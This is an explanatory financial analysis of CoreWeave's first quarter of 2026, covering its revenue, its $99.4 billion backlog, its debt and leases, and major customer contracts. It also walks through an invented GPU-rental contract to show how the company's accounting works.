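# CoreWeave's first quarter of 2026: $2.08 billion in revenue and a backlog near $100 billion

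## What CoreWeave sells and how to read its results

CoreWeave is an American company that rents computing power for artificial intelligence. In its results release of May 7, 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $2.08 billion for the first three months of the year, operating expenses of $2.22 billion and a net loss of $740 million. It also reported a revenue backlog of $99.4 billion, its own count of future revenue from signed contracts if it delivers the service.

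### The service and its customers

AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them. Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs working as one machine, so a developer also needs a special network to move data between them very fast, a lot of electricity, and cooling, which has to be liquid for the densest racks. The developer also needs software to divide the work among the GPUs and detect hardware that is about to fail.

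CoreWeave sells all of this together, along with data storage. Its monitoring program, Mission Control, gives early warning of faulty machines so technicians can replace them before they delay a customer's job, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Its customers include AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, large technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, and trading firms such as Jane Street.

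Some of these customers are also rivals. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run their own data centers around the world and sell general-purpose computing alongside many other products. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer and narrower kind of company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI. Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar deal with CoreWeave in mid-2023 when it ran short of GPUs for its own cloud, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. Hyperscalers can fund new data centers with profits from their other businesses, but CoreWeave has no such businesses and borrows against its customers' contracts.

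Activant Capital considers what neoclouds sell a commodity because they all offer access to the same Nvidia chips. CoreWeave disagrees, citing its software and how quickly it brings new chips into use. The disagreement matters mainly when a contract ends and CoreWeave has to find another customer for the chips, because the price is generally fixed until then.

### One contract, from signature to last bill

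This example uses an invented contract with round numbers, in proportions close to CoreWeave's own. A neocloud agrees to supply computing power for five years at $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total, and needs $600 million of chips to do it.

When the customer signs the contract, no money has moved and the neocloud has done no work, so the $1 billion appears only in the backlog. The contract is take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity it reserves whether or not it uses it. Such contracts brought in 98 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator. The rest came from customers who pay by the hour for what they use.

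The invented customer then prepays 20 percent of the contract's value, or $200 million. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published for its first public share offering in March 2025, put the average prepayment at 15 to 25 percent. The neocloud's cash rises by $200 million, and so does its deferred revenue, a liability for the service it now owes the customer. None of the money counts as revenue yet.

Suppliers want payment when they deliver the chips. The prepayment covers a third of the $600 million bill, and the neocloud borrows the other $400 million at 10 percent a year. (At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave's effective rates ran from 2 percent on notes that holders can convert into shares to 15 percent on its first GPU-backed loan.) The loan raises cash and debt by $400 million each. When the neocloud pays the suppliers, its cash falls by $600 million and an asset called construction in progress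 rises by the same amount.

Spending on things that will last for years is capital expenditure. It does not count as an expense when the purchase is made, because the neocloud has exchanged cash for equipment. On CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal put capital expenditure for the quarter at $6.8 billion. That is more than three times the quarter's revenue, and most of it will reduce profits only in later years.

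CoreWeave leases most of the data centers that house its chips, generally for an initial term of five to fifteen years. The neocloud leases one for ten years at $30 million a year. When the lease begins, it records the present value of the rent, about $184 million at a 10 percent interest rate, both as an asset (the right to use the building) and as a liability (the rent owed). Companies report this lease liability separately from their debt, although they are just as obliged to pay rent as to repay a loan. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $25.1 billion of debt and another $10.1 billion of operating lease liabilities.

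Technicians now install the equipment. The example uses three months for this, the typical period CoreWeave gave in 2025, though Agrawal's more recent figure for fitting out a building is one to two months. The neocloud has no revenue during this time, but it already pays $50 million a year for rent, power and staff, plus interest on the loan.

Once service starts, CoreWeave reclassifies the chips from construction in progress to equipment in use and begins depreciating them, which spreads their cost over the years they are expected to last. The straight-line method charges the same amount each year, so $600 million of chips depreciated over six years adds $100 million a year in expenses. Depreciation uses no cash, because the company paid for the chips when they arrived. Investors disagree about how long GPUs last, and the lifespan a company assumes affects its reported profit.

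Each month the neocloud records $16.7 million of revenue and bills the customer, and the bill is a receivable until the customer pays. For the first four years, the customer pays in cash. In the fifth year the prepayment covers the bills, which is CoreWeave's usual arrangement, so the neocloud keeps reporting revenue but receives no cash, and deferred revenue falls to zero.

### A loss in the first year, a profit over the life

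Operating expenses are the cost of running the business in a given period. Here they consist of rent, power, staff and depreciation; a real company also has sales and head-office costs. Net income is revenue minus operating expenses, interest and tax, and a negative result is called a net loss. The table also leaves out tax and assumes the neocloud repays $100 million of its loan at the end of each of the first four years of service.

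| $ million | Installation (3 months) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Rent, power, staff | −12.5 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 | −262.5 |
| Depreciation | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −500 |
| Interest | −10 | −40 | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 | −110 |
| Profit or loss | −22.5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 127.5 |

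The first twelve months cover three months of installation and nine months of service. In that time the neocloud earns $150 million in revenue and spends $165 million, a loss of $15 million. Over the whole contract it makes a profit of $127.5 million. It loses money early because it has costs but no revenue during installation, and because interest is highest at the start, when the loan is largest.

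Adjusted EBITDA makes the same twelve months look much better. It is CoreWeave's measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization (the equivalent of depreciation for things like software and patents), pay in shares and some smaller items. The invented contract has adjusted EBITDA of $100 million and a net loss of $15 million. CoreWeave's first quarter shows a similar split, with adjusted EBITDA of $1.16 billion and a net loss of $740 million. The measure is useful for judging how much money the service produces before the cost of the chips, but it excludes depreciation and interest, which are most of the difficulty for a company whose main cost is chips bought with borrowed money.

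In 2025, CoreWeave used adjusted EBITDA to estimate that its average contract earns back the investment in about 2.5 years. The method subtracts the prepayment from the cost of the equipment and divides the rest by a year's adjusted EBITDA. In the example, this is $400 million divided by $150 million, or 2.7 years. But the method ignores interest. With interest and the three idle months included, the neocloud needs nearly three and a half of the five years of service to earn back its investment.

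Growth makes the early losses look worse. Suppose the neocloud starts one such contract in its first year, three in its second and nine in its third. It loses $15 million, then $27.5 million, then $55 million, although every contract will end in profit. If it instead starts one, two and then four, it makes a $2.5 million profit in the third year. CoreWeave's recent growth is closer to the slower case. According to CoreWeave, its running capacity was about 2.4 times as large at the end of 2025 as a year earlier; in the slower example, the number of running contracts goes from three to seven in the third year.

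In May 2026 Agrawal attributed the company's thin margins to the early costs of new deployments and called them "timing based, not economic". He said a new deployment typically earns a contribution margin in the mid-20s percent by the third month, meaning that roughly a quarter of its revenue is left after its own costs. The invented contract has the same margin, with $50 million of its $200 million in revenue left after rent, power, staff and depreciation.

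The example only partly supports his explanation. At a pace of growth like CoreWeave's, the invented neocloud becomes profitable by its third year, and a company that had priced its contracts too low would also lose money while it grew. The margin he gave is also before interest. A quarter of CoreWeave's $2.08 billion in revenue is about $520 million, which is less than its $536 million in interest for the same three months. This comparison slightly overstates the burden, because part of that interest was probably for equipment that was not yet earning revenue. Still, it suggests that a contract with a healthy-looking margin may leave little after interest.

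### What would turn the profit into a loss

Take-or-pay protects the neocloud if a customer has no use for the chips, but not if the neocloud is late, because many contracts start only when the capacity is ready. Each extra month of delay costs the hypothetical neocloud $7.5 million in running costs and interest. Seventeen more months would use up the whole profit, assuming the customer waited that long.

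Higher running costs are a smaller danger, because those costs would have to rise by nearly half and stay there to wipe out the $127.5 million. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in May 2026 that the company already has purchase orders for the equipment when it prices a deal, and that it in effect passes the cost of electricity on to the customer. If that holds across its contracts, rising equipment or electricity prices should do limited harm to deals it has already signed.

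If the invented customer goes bankrupt after two years, the neocloud still owes its lender $200 million and has already spent the prepayment on chips. A new customer at half the price would bring in $100 million a year, leaving $50 million after running costs. The neocloud owes $120 million in principal and interest in the third year alone, so it would be $70 million short that year.

The neocloud can also lose money on a contract that its customer pays in full. At the end of the fifth year, the chips are still on the books at $100 million, and the lease has four and three-quarter years left, with $142.5 million of rent to pay. If nobody wants the chips or the building by then, the neocloud ends up losing $115 million on the contract. CoreWeave's leases also outlast its customer contracts. Its contracts for new capacity average about five years, while its operating leases had an average of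 eleven years left in March 2026.

So the second customer matters a great deal. CoreWeave has some evidence in its favor. It said in 2025 that it had placed its older A100 chips in new contracts, and Intrator said in May 2026 that average prices for the A100 and several other earlier Nvidia chips had risen during the quarter. But both statements were made during a shortage, and most of the contracts signed in 2026 will end in the 2030s.

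### Active and contracted power

Neoclouds report their size in megawatts or gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a data center can run. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave ran more than 250,000 GPUs on more than 360 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including supporting equipment.

Active power is the capacity that already reaches CoreWeave's data centers. Contracted power is the total the company has secured through leases and other agreements, much of it in buildings that are not ready. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had more than 1 gigawatt active and more than 3.5 gigawatts contracted, and it expected most of the contracted power to be active by the end of 2027. Active power is therefore the better guide to revenue in the next few months, while contracted power shows how much the company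 could grow if the buildings are ready on time.

"Contracted" power here means power that CoreWeave has secured from its suppliers, whether or not a customer has rented it. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management reported 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power, of which more than 1 gigawatt was still for sale. An increase in contracted power raises both what CoreWeave can sell and what it will have to pay. By the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had signed leases, mainly for data centers, that had not yet begun and would cost an estimated $40.7 billion in rent over their terms. Another site, with 525 megawatts, will add between $18.7 billion and $19.6 billion over sixteen years. Neither amount was on the balance sheet, because CoreWeave records a lease there only when it begins.

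## From cryptocurrency mining to a $66.8 billion backlog, 2017 to February 2026

Three former commodities traders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, founded the company in New Jersey in September 2017 under the name Atlantic Crypto. They used GPUs to mine ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Miners raced one another through huge numbers of simple calculations to earn newly issued coins, so their income rose and fell with the coin's price. After prices crashed in 2018, the founders began renting out their GPUs, which could do other work. In December 2019 they renamed the company CoreWeave.

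The rental business stayed small for another three years, with revenue of $16 million in 2022. That summer CoreWeave spent about $100 million on Nvidia's new H100 chips, and it had them ready to rent when demand for AI computing jumped in 2023.

CoreWeave's revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.92 billion in 2024, according to its listing prospectus. Most of the increase came from Microsoft, whose payments grew from $81 million to about $1.2 billion, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025), and whose share of revenue grew from 35 to 62 percent. Microsoft and the second-largest customer together accounted for 77 percent of 2024 revenue.

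CoreWeave's net loss of $863 million in 2024 makes the business look worse than it was, because about $756 million of it was a loss on paper. The company had given some early investors notes they could convert into shares, and warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. These rights became more valuable as the company did, and it had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, although it paid out no cash. Before that loss, interest and tax, CoreWeave had an operating profit of $324 million after running costs and depreciation, which was not enough to cover its $361 million interest bill.

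Those loans totaled nearly $8 billion at the end of the year, NBC San Diego reported, or about four times annual revenue. Against this debt, CoreWeave had $15.1 billion of remaining performance obligations, the part of future contract revenue that accounting rules require companies to disclose. Agrawal later said that a single customer, which he did not name but was almost certainly Microsoft, had made up about 85 percent of the backlog at the start of 2025.

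### The stock market listing of March 2025

CoreWeave first hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each. At the middle of that range, the offering would have raised $2.5 billion and valued the company at $29.1 billion, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new listings. CoreWeave instead sold 37.5 million shares at $40, raising $1.5 billion, and trading began on March 28. That price valued the company at about $22.5 billion on the same basis. Private investors had last valued it at $23 billion, according to Fortune (2025), so public investors paid no premium for its growth since then.

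Little of the money from the listing was available for chips. CoreWeave expected to keep about $1.4 billion after costs. It planned to use about $1 billion to repay one loan and set aside about $500 million as security for another, which together slightly exceed the proceeds. The listing strengthened the company's finances, but the money went mainly toward debts for capacity that CoreWeave had already built or ordered.

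The founders kept about 80 percent of the votes because most of their shares carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders who dislike the pace of spending therefore cannot outvote them.

Shortly before the listing, CoreWeave also signed a contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, worth up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. As part of the deal, CoreWeave gave OpenAI $350 million of its shares for free. Accounting rules treat shares given to a customer as a discount, so the prospectus counts only up to $11.55 billion of future revenue from the contract. The contract let CoreWeave tell investors that Microsoft would make up less than half of its contracted future revenue. However, OpenAI was a less creditworthy customer than Microsoft because it relied on outside investors to fund much of its spending.

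### How the backlog quadrupled in 2025

New contracts add to the backlog, and CoreWeave subtracts revenue from it as it delivers the service. The value of new contracts in a quarter is therefore roughly the change in the backlog plus that quarter's revenue.

| Date | Backlog ($ billion) | Main contracts added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | 15.1 | – |
| Listing, March 2025 | 26.7 | OpenAI, up to $11.9 billion |
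| End of June 2025 | 30 | OpenAI, about $4 billion |
| End of September 2025 | 55.6 | Meta, up to $14.2 billion; OpenAI, up to $6.5 billion; Nvidia, $6.3 billion |
| End of December 2025 | 66.8 | Two hyperscalers (amounts undisclosed) and many smaller customers |

The first figure covers only remaining performance obligations, and the second adds the OpenAI contract. The later figures are CoreWeave's revenue backlog, which also includes other amounts the company expects to earn under signed contracts.

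CoreWeave and OpenAI signed their third agreement, worth up to $6.5 billion, in September 2025. CoreWeave put the total for all three at up to $22.4 billion. Subtracting the first and third agreements from that total gives $4 billion for the second, from May 2025.

The backlog made by far its largest jump in the third quarter, from $30 billion to $55.6 billion. Since CoreWeave also delivered $1.4 billion of revenue, that rise means about $27 billion of new business. Meta, the owner of Facebook, signed its first large contract, for up to $14.2 billion through December 2031 with an option to expand. Together with OpenAI's third agreement and a $6.3 billion deal with Nvidia, that contract brings the total to $27 billion, almost exactly the amount of new business. Meta committed another $21 billion in 2026.

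The match is a little too close, because CoreWeave also signed a sixth contract with an unnamed hyperscaler and several smaller deals that quarter, and the sum leaves no room for them. The announced amounts are "up to" figures, and CoreWeave most likely counts less than the maximum for some of them. OpenAI's share of the backlog also suggests this. On CoreWeave's November call, Agrawal said that no customer made up more than about 35 percent of the backlog, which is $19.5 billion, or $2.9 billion less than OpenAI's announced total. The $350 million of shares explains a little of that gap. Service already delivered explains a little more, but OpenAI accounted for less than a tenth of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, so about $2 billion remains unexplained.

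Unlike the other deals, the one with Nvidia lets CoreWeave interrupt the customer's use of reserved capacity and rent the same chips to someone else. If nobody else wants them, Nvidia pays. CoreWeave can therefore serve young companies that cannot commit for years, without the risk of idle chips. Under accounting rules, remaining performance obligations exclude whatever CoreWeave expects to resell, so most of the contract appears only in the revenue backlog.

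The backlog grew by another $11.2 billion in the fourth quarter. Together with $1.6 billion of revenue, that makes nearly $13 billion of new business. No single announced contract accounts for that total. CoreWeave said both of its existing hyperscaler customers had signed for more. It also said it had added about twice as many new reserved-capacity customers as in any earlier quarter, including the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition.

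Longer contracts also account for part of the year's backlog growth. The average length rose from about four years to about five. A customer who rents the same chips for five years instead of four adds 25 percent more to the backlog without increasing next year's revenue. The extra year is still valuable, especially to a lender, but it made the backlog grow faster than the computing power customers had ordered.

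The backlog also became less dependent on one customer, whose share fell from 85 percent in January to about 50 percent in June and 35 percent in September. But Microsoft's share of revenue rose from 62 percent in 2024 to about 67 percent in 2025, because the OpenAI and Meta contracts had barely begun to produce revenue. To depend less on Microsoft for revenue, CoreWeave had to get the new data centers running.

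### The failed bid for Core Scientific

CoreWeave relied mostly on landlords for those data centers. One of the most important was Core Scientific, a bitcoin mining company whose sites already had large power connections. In March 2025, Blockspace valued Core Scientific's twelve-year contracts to rent space to CoreWeave at $10.2 billion.

CoreWeave tried twice to buy Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner. The miner rejected an offer of about $1 billion in June 2024. In July 2025 its board accepted one of about $9 billion, but its shareholders voted the deal down in October. CoreWeave's own leases probably contributed a good deal to the higher price, since they gave the miner a decade of income from AI.

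The purchase would have let CoreWeave own these sites instead of renting them and given it more control over the construction schedule. Intrator said afterwards that the price the shareholders wanted was "simply not a price that was appropriate for CoreWeave", and that the outcome would not slow the company's growth. CoreWeave continued to lease about 590 megawatts from Core Scientific, a fifth of all the power it had contracted.

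CoreWeave was also starting to build its own data centers in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and Lancaster, Pennsylvania. It planned to spend up to $6 billion on the Lancaster site, which would start at 100 megawatts. Intrator said building would help spread the risk of late delivery, and that CoreWeave would also keep leasing.

### November 2025: a building arrives late

Investors were watching the backlog when CoreWeave reported its third-quarter results on November 10, 2025. Wall Street's target was $50 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and CoreWeave comfortably exceeded it. The company also lowered its forecasts for the rest of the year that day.

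An outside developer was behind schedule with a data center, leaving CoreWeave without a powered shell, the industry's term for a finished building with its electrical supply connected, ready for a tenant to install chips. CoreWeave had the customer and was buying the equipment, and Intrator said electricity was not the problem. Analysts asked whether the developer was Core Scientific, and Intrator declined to say.

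This one developer had a large effect on CoreWeave's forecasts. The company now expected 2025 revenue of $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion. It cut its capital expenditure forecast by about 40 percent, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, and said the whole cut came from this developer.

CoreWeave was still spending despite the second cut, and it expected most of the missing $8–9 billion to appear as equipment waiting for a building. The company does not count construction in progress as capital expenditure until the equipment enters service. In the third quarter it reported capital expenditure of only $1.9 billion, but its cash payments for equipment came to $3.3 billion. Construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion to $6.9 billion. That $6.9 billion was a third of all its property and equipment, and it was not earning revenue.

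The customer, which CoreWeave did not name, agreed to later start and end dates. It would still get the capacity for the full term and pay the full value of the contract, so the delay did not reduce the backlog.

This is good evidence that the contract was sound, but it also shows a weakness of the backlog as a measure, because the total is the same whether a data center opens on time or six months late. CoreWeave must still pay interest and overheads during a delay. It has some protection because it draws most of its long-term loans in instalments as data centers come into operation. Suppliers also seem to have carried part of the cost for a time, as accrued liabilities (bills owed but not yet paid) rose from $0.4 billion to $3.2 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

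The shortage of computing power also helps explain the customer's patience. Intrator described demand as far greater than supply, and a customer who left would have had to wait for another provider. If computing power were plentiful and getting cheaper, the customer would have good reason to use a delay to ask for a lower price. CoreWeave did not disclose whether the contract allowed the customer to cancel.

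Intrator expected such delays to matter less as the company grew. With 590 megawatts running, a late block of 200 or 300 megawatts could disrupt a quarter's results, but with 2.9 gigawatts running, a 100-megawatt site that opened two weeks late would barely affect them. This reasoning holds for unrelated delays but applies less well to a shortage that affects every developer at once, and in the same call he described the shortage of powered shells as a "systemic problem" for the industry.

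CoreWeave caught up sooner than it had forecast. By its February call, it had delivered more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to the affected customer. Capital expenditure for 2025 was $14.9 billion, above the reduced range, because more equipment had entered service before the end of December.

Yet revenue was no higher than forecast, and a Morgan Stanley analyst asked why. Management answered that much of the capacity had come online late in the quarter, so the revenue would follow in 2026. The costs had already started, and adjusted operating income (operating profit before stock-based pay and some acquisition costs) fell from $217 million in the third quarter to $88 million in the fourth. CoreWeave attributed the weak fourth quarter to fast delivery, after saying that the third quarter had benefited partly because it was not yet paying for the delayed building.

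### February 2026: a plan to spend $30–35 billion

CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.13 billion for 2025, 168 percent more than in 2024. Its debt grew at the same rate, and its backlog grew much faster.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.92 | 5.13 |
| Operating profit or loss | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| Interest | 0.36 | 1.23 |
| Net loss | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| Debt at year-end | 7.9 | 21.4 |
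| Backlog at year-end | 15.1 | 66.8 |

CoreWeave went from an operating profit to a small loss because stock-based compensation rose from $31 million to $630 million after the listing. Excluding that compensation and acquisition costs, operating income nearly doubled to $666 million. Interest expense more than tripled, to almost twice that adjusted income.

CoreWeave planned capital expenditure of $30–35 billion for 2026, at least twice the 2025 figure. Agrawal said substantially all of the spending was for contracts customers had already signed. The company expected to bring in $12–13 billion in revenue that year and to double its active power to more than 1.7 gigawatts by December. Every contract for new capacity in the backlog was due to begin producing revenue before the end of 2026.

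CoreWeave could not pay for this from its own business. Operations had brought in $3.1 billion of cash in 2025, about a tenth of the planned spending, and that figure depended on a $4.2 billion increase in customer prepayments. The company also held $4.2 billion in cash and securities at year-end. Nearly all the rest would have to come from new loans, new shares and further prepayments. Intrator said that loans secured on the chips and the customer contracts would remain the main source.

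CoreWeave's shares fell in after-hours trading following the announcement, by 8 to 9 percent according to Parameter's *CoreWeave shares sink on disappointing Q1 revenue forecast despite strong Q4 growth* and by more than 10 percent according to the investing site Longport. The full-year forecast was in line with analysts' expectations, but the first-quarter revenue forecast of $1.9–2.0 billion was well short of the $2.29 billion they expected. CoreWeave also expected almost no adjusted operating income that quarter. It was asking investors to accept lower profits and far more debt now in return for revenue that would arrive mostly in the second half of the year.

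Supporters had a good deal of evidence by then. The backlog had grown from 1.9 times the company's debt to 3.1 times, and as of September, more than 60 percent of it came from customers with investment-grade credit ratings. The average interest rate on CoreWeave's debt had fallen by three percentage points in a year. Nvidia had just bought $2 billion of its shares. CoreWeave had lost no contracts over its one serious delay. One customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100 chips two quarters early, at a price within 5 percent of the original. Intrator said that CoreWeave did not sign a customer until it knew where the data center, power, chips and financing would come from.

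The doubts were mostly about business beyond the signed contracts, or about the cost of fulfilling them. In November, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley had relayed a worry he often heard, that AI developers were ordering more capacity than they would need. Intrator replied that CoreWeave could move its equipment from one customer to another. That helps if one developer fails while others grow, but not if they all cut back together. An analyst from Goldman Sachs asked what would keep CoreWeave in business in three or four years, once supply had caught up with demand. Intrator cited its software and its specialization in AI, neither of which had yet been tested in a glut.

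The improved ratio of backlog to debt also makes the company look stronger than it was. The $21.4 billion of debt had paid for equipment CoreWeave already owned, while much of the $66.8 billion backlog depended on equipment it had yet to buy. If it borrowed even $20 billion of the $30–35 billion it planned to spend in 2026, its debt would nearly double to serve largely the same contracts, and the ratio would fall back to about 1.6.

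## The contracts behind the $99.4 billion backlog

CoreWeave's debt grew in early 2026, as planned, but its backlog grew faster. At the end of March the backlog was $99.4 billion, about four times the company's $25.1 billion of debt, up from 3.1 times three months earlier. Nearly two-thirds of the increase in the backlog came from one contract, which Meta signed on the last day of the quarter.

### What CoreWeave counts

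CoreWeave defines revenue backlog as its remaining performance obligations plus other amounts it estimates it will record as revenue later under committed customer contracts. Both parts are "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements", so CoreWeave earns the money only if it delivers the capacity and keeps it running.

Almost all of the $99.4 billion backlog is remaining performance obligations. CoreWeave put these at $98.8 billion in its quarterly filing, which leaves $0.6 billion for other amounts.

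The $98.8 billion is an estimate of what CoreWeave will earn. It is lower than the sum of the contract prices because CoreWeave has subtracted the credits it expects to give customers for interrupted service, the revenue it may lose through late delivery, and the reserved capacity it has the right to resell. It bases these deductions on past experience and the terms of each contract, but does not publish their size.

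The $0.6 billion in other amounts is surprisingly small, since most of Nvidia's $6.3 billion contract belonged in that category in autumn 2025. It belonged there because CoreWeave could resell the capacity that Nvidia had reserved. CoreWeave did not explain the small figure. By March, it may have rented much of that capacity to other customers, whose contracts count as remaining performance obligations, or it may have lowered its estimate of how much it would resell.

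The backlog also includes service that CoreWeave has already billed. Deferred revenue, mostly customer prepayments, was $7.5 billion at the end of March, which leaves about $91 billion still to bill. The lower figure is more useful to a lender because CoreWeave has generally spent the prepayments already.

### How a customer can delay, leave or get money back

Take-or-pay terms give CoreWeave little protection if the company fails to deliver. If a contract starts only when CoreWeave hands over the capacity, a late building delays the customer's payments, as happened in November 2025. Customers' contracts also specify Nvidia GPUs, so CoreWeave cannot substitute another company's chips during an Nvidia shortage.

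Once the service is running, CoreWeave guarantees most customers a minimum level of availability and owes them credits or refunds if it falls short. It has given such credits before, including to a customer whose project needed more power than the site could supply. After a serious failure, a customer may be able to end the contract. CoreWeave warns investors that it might then have to return prepaid money, make further payments to the customer and give up the customer's remaining payments.

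The terms of Meta's contract are a little clearer. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), either company can terminate the agreement for cause, which usually means a serious breach by the other side. The filing doesn't mention a right for Meta to end the contract simply because it ordered more than it needs.

A valid contract does not help much if the customer runs out of money. CoreWeave checks its customers' credit and may ask for prepayments, guarantees or letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not), but it has no credit insurance. The $7.5 billion of deferred revenue equals about 8 percent of the remaining performance obligations, so prepayments would cover only a small part of a large customer's default.

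### The contracts of early 2026

Meta's new order is worth about $21 billion. It covers new capacity through December 20, 2032, and an option Meta exercised for additional capacity through April 10, 2032. The option came with Meta's first large contract, from September 2025, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Signs $14.2B Cloud Capacity Agreement with Meta*. CoreWeave did not say how much of the $21 billion comes from each part.

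When it announced the deal on April 9, CoreWeave (2026) said it would supply Meta from several unnamed locations. These will include some of the first installations of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. CoreWeave expected to begin installing Rubin in the second half of 2026, so this part of the contract depends on a system that was not yet in service when Meta signed. Meta plans to use the capacity for inference, or running trained AI models for users.

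The two companies signed on March 31, so the order counts toward the first quarter's backlog but contributed nothing to its revenue. If they had signed a day later, CoreWeave would have reported a backlog of about $78 billion, up $11.6 billion, almost the same increase as in the previous quarter. This one order accounted for much of what Intrator described to analysts as the "strongest quarter for customer bookings."

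The trading firm Jane Street, already a customer, added $6 billion during the quarter. It uses CoreWeave's GPUs for machine learning. In April, it also bought $1 billion of new CoreWeave shares at $109 each, whereas OpenAI had received its shares for free. The purchase gives Jane Street a financial interest in CoreWeave's survival, but CoreWeave now depends on the same firm for part of its funding and part of its revenue.

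Anthropic became a customer in the first quarter. CoreWeave described a multi-year agreement covering both the development and the deployment of Claude. It gave no price, but the size of the backlog allows a rough upper limit. On CoreWeave's May call, Agrawal said that AI companies and model developers without an investment-grade credit rating made up less than 30 percent of the backlog, or under $30 billion. OpenAI probably accounts for about $19 billion of that, judging from its share in September and the service it has received since. If CoreWeave puts Anthropic in the same category, Anthropic's contract is worth less than the remaining $11 billion or so, which also covers Cohere, Mistral, Perplexity and many others.

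The smaller deals included expansions by Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models. New customers included Hudson River Trading, a competitor of Jane Street, and World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional spaces. CoreWeave said financial firms now made up nearly $10 billion of the backlog. Companies working on robotics, self-driving vehicles and similar uses made up more than $1 billion.

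### More than $40 billion signed, $34.7 billion added

Intrator put the quarter's new commitments at more than $40 billion. Adding that to the opening backlog of $66.8 billion and subtracting the quarter's $2.1 billion of revenue gives at least $104.7 billion. CoreWeave reported $99.4 billion, at least $5.3 billion less.

CoreWeave has not published a reconciliation, and no analyst asked for one on the call. Part of the gap probably exists because some new commitments are "up to" figures, from which CoreWeave makes the deductions described above. In September, about $2 billion of OpenAI's announced $22.4 billion was missing from the backlog with no obvious explanation. If CoreWeave reduced the new contracts by the same proportion, the deduction would be about $3.6 billion, or two-thirds of the gap.

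Resold capacity could explain some of the rest. Suppose CoreWeave rents a new customer $3 billion of the capacity that Nvidia had reserved. CoreWeave has signed $3 billion of new commitments, but the backlog stays the same because they replace Nvidia's $3 billion. Such resales would also explain why so little of the backlog now falls outside remaining performance obligations.

A less favorable possibility is that an older contract shrank. During the quarter, CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion from deferred revenue to an account called customer liabilities, which rose from $137 million to $1.47 billion. This suggests that CoreWeave may owe customers at least some of that money as something other than service, such as a refund. The company gave no reason for the change. At the usual prepayment of 15 to 25 percent, $1.3 billion would correspond to contracts worth between $5.2 billion and $8.7 billion,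 a range that also includes the gap.

That match could easily be a coincidence. For example, a customer might have renegotiated its payment terms and kept the whole contract. But CoreWeave reports only the total, so a cancellation or reduction of several billion dollars would be hard to see in a quarter with so much new business. The safer figure for the quarter's growth is therefore the net $34.7 billion, the increase in the backlog plus the revenue delivered.

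### When the backlog should become revenue

CoreWeave expects to record 36 percent of its backlog as revenue within 24 months and 75 percent within four years. The filing applies these percentages to the $98.8 billion of remaining performance obligations, while Agrawal applied them to the full $99.4 billion. The difference is too small to matter, and the table uses the larger figure. It compares each period with annualized revenue of $8.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

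| Period | Share of backlog | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue per year ($ billion) | Compared with early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 – March 2028 | 36% | 35.8 | 17.9 | 2.2 times |
| April 2028 – March 2030 | 39% | 38.8 | 19.4 | 2.3 times |
| April 2030 – March 2033 | 25% | 24.9 | 8.3 | The same |

Agrawal called the backlog "near-term weighted". That is true of the first four years compared with the last three, but CoreWeave expects slightly more revenue in years three and four than in years one and two.

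The schedule fits the company's other forecasts. CoreWeave forecast $12–13 billion of revenue for 2026 and had already earned $2.1 billion of it. At the middle of that range, it would earn about $10.4 billion from April to December. That leaves about $25 billion of the $35.8 billion for the following fifteen months, or about $20 billion a year. CoreWeave also forecast its annualized revenue, which is the current pace extended over a full year. It expected $18–19 billion at the end of 2026 and more than $30 billion at the end of 2027, with over 75 percent of the 2027 figure already under contract. Contracted revenue would therefore rise from about $18.5 billion a year to at least $22.5 billion during 2027, an average of about $20.5 billion, which is close to the schedule's pace.

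These forecasts are consistent, but they could all be wrong together because they depend on the same buildings. CoreWeave starts recording revenue from each data hall once it has tested the GPUs and handed them to the customer. In February it expected every contract for new capacity to start producing revenue before the end of 2026. By May the start dates ran through 2027, mainly because the newest customers had bought capacity for that year.

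If all the new capacity arrived three months late, CoreWeave would receive roughly $3.5 billion less revenue by March 2028, about a tenth of what it expects from the backlog in that time. This estimate is a quarter of the difference between today's annual revenue pace and the $22.5 billion pace expected at the end of 2027. Customers who accepted the new dates would still pay, but later.

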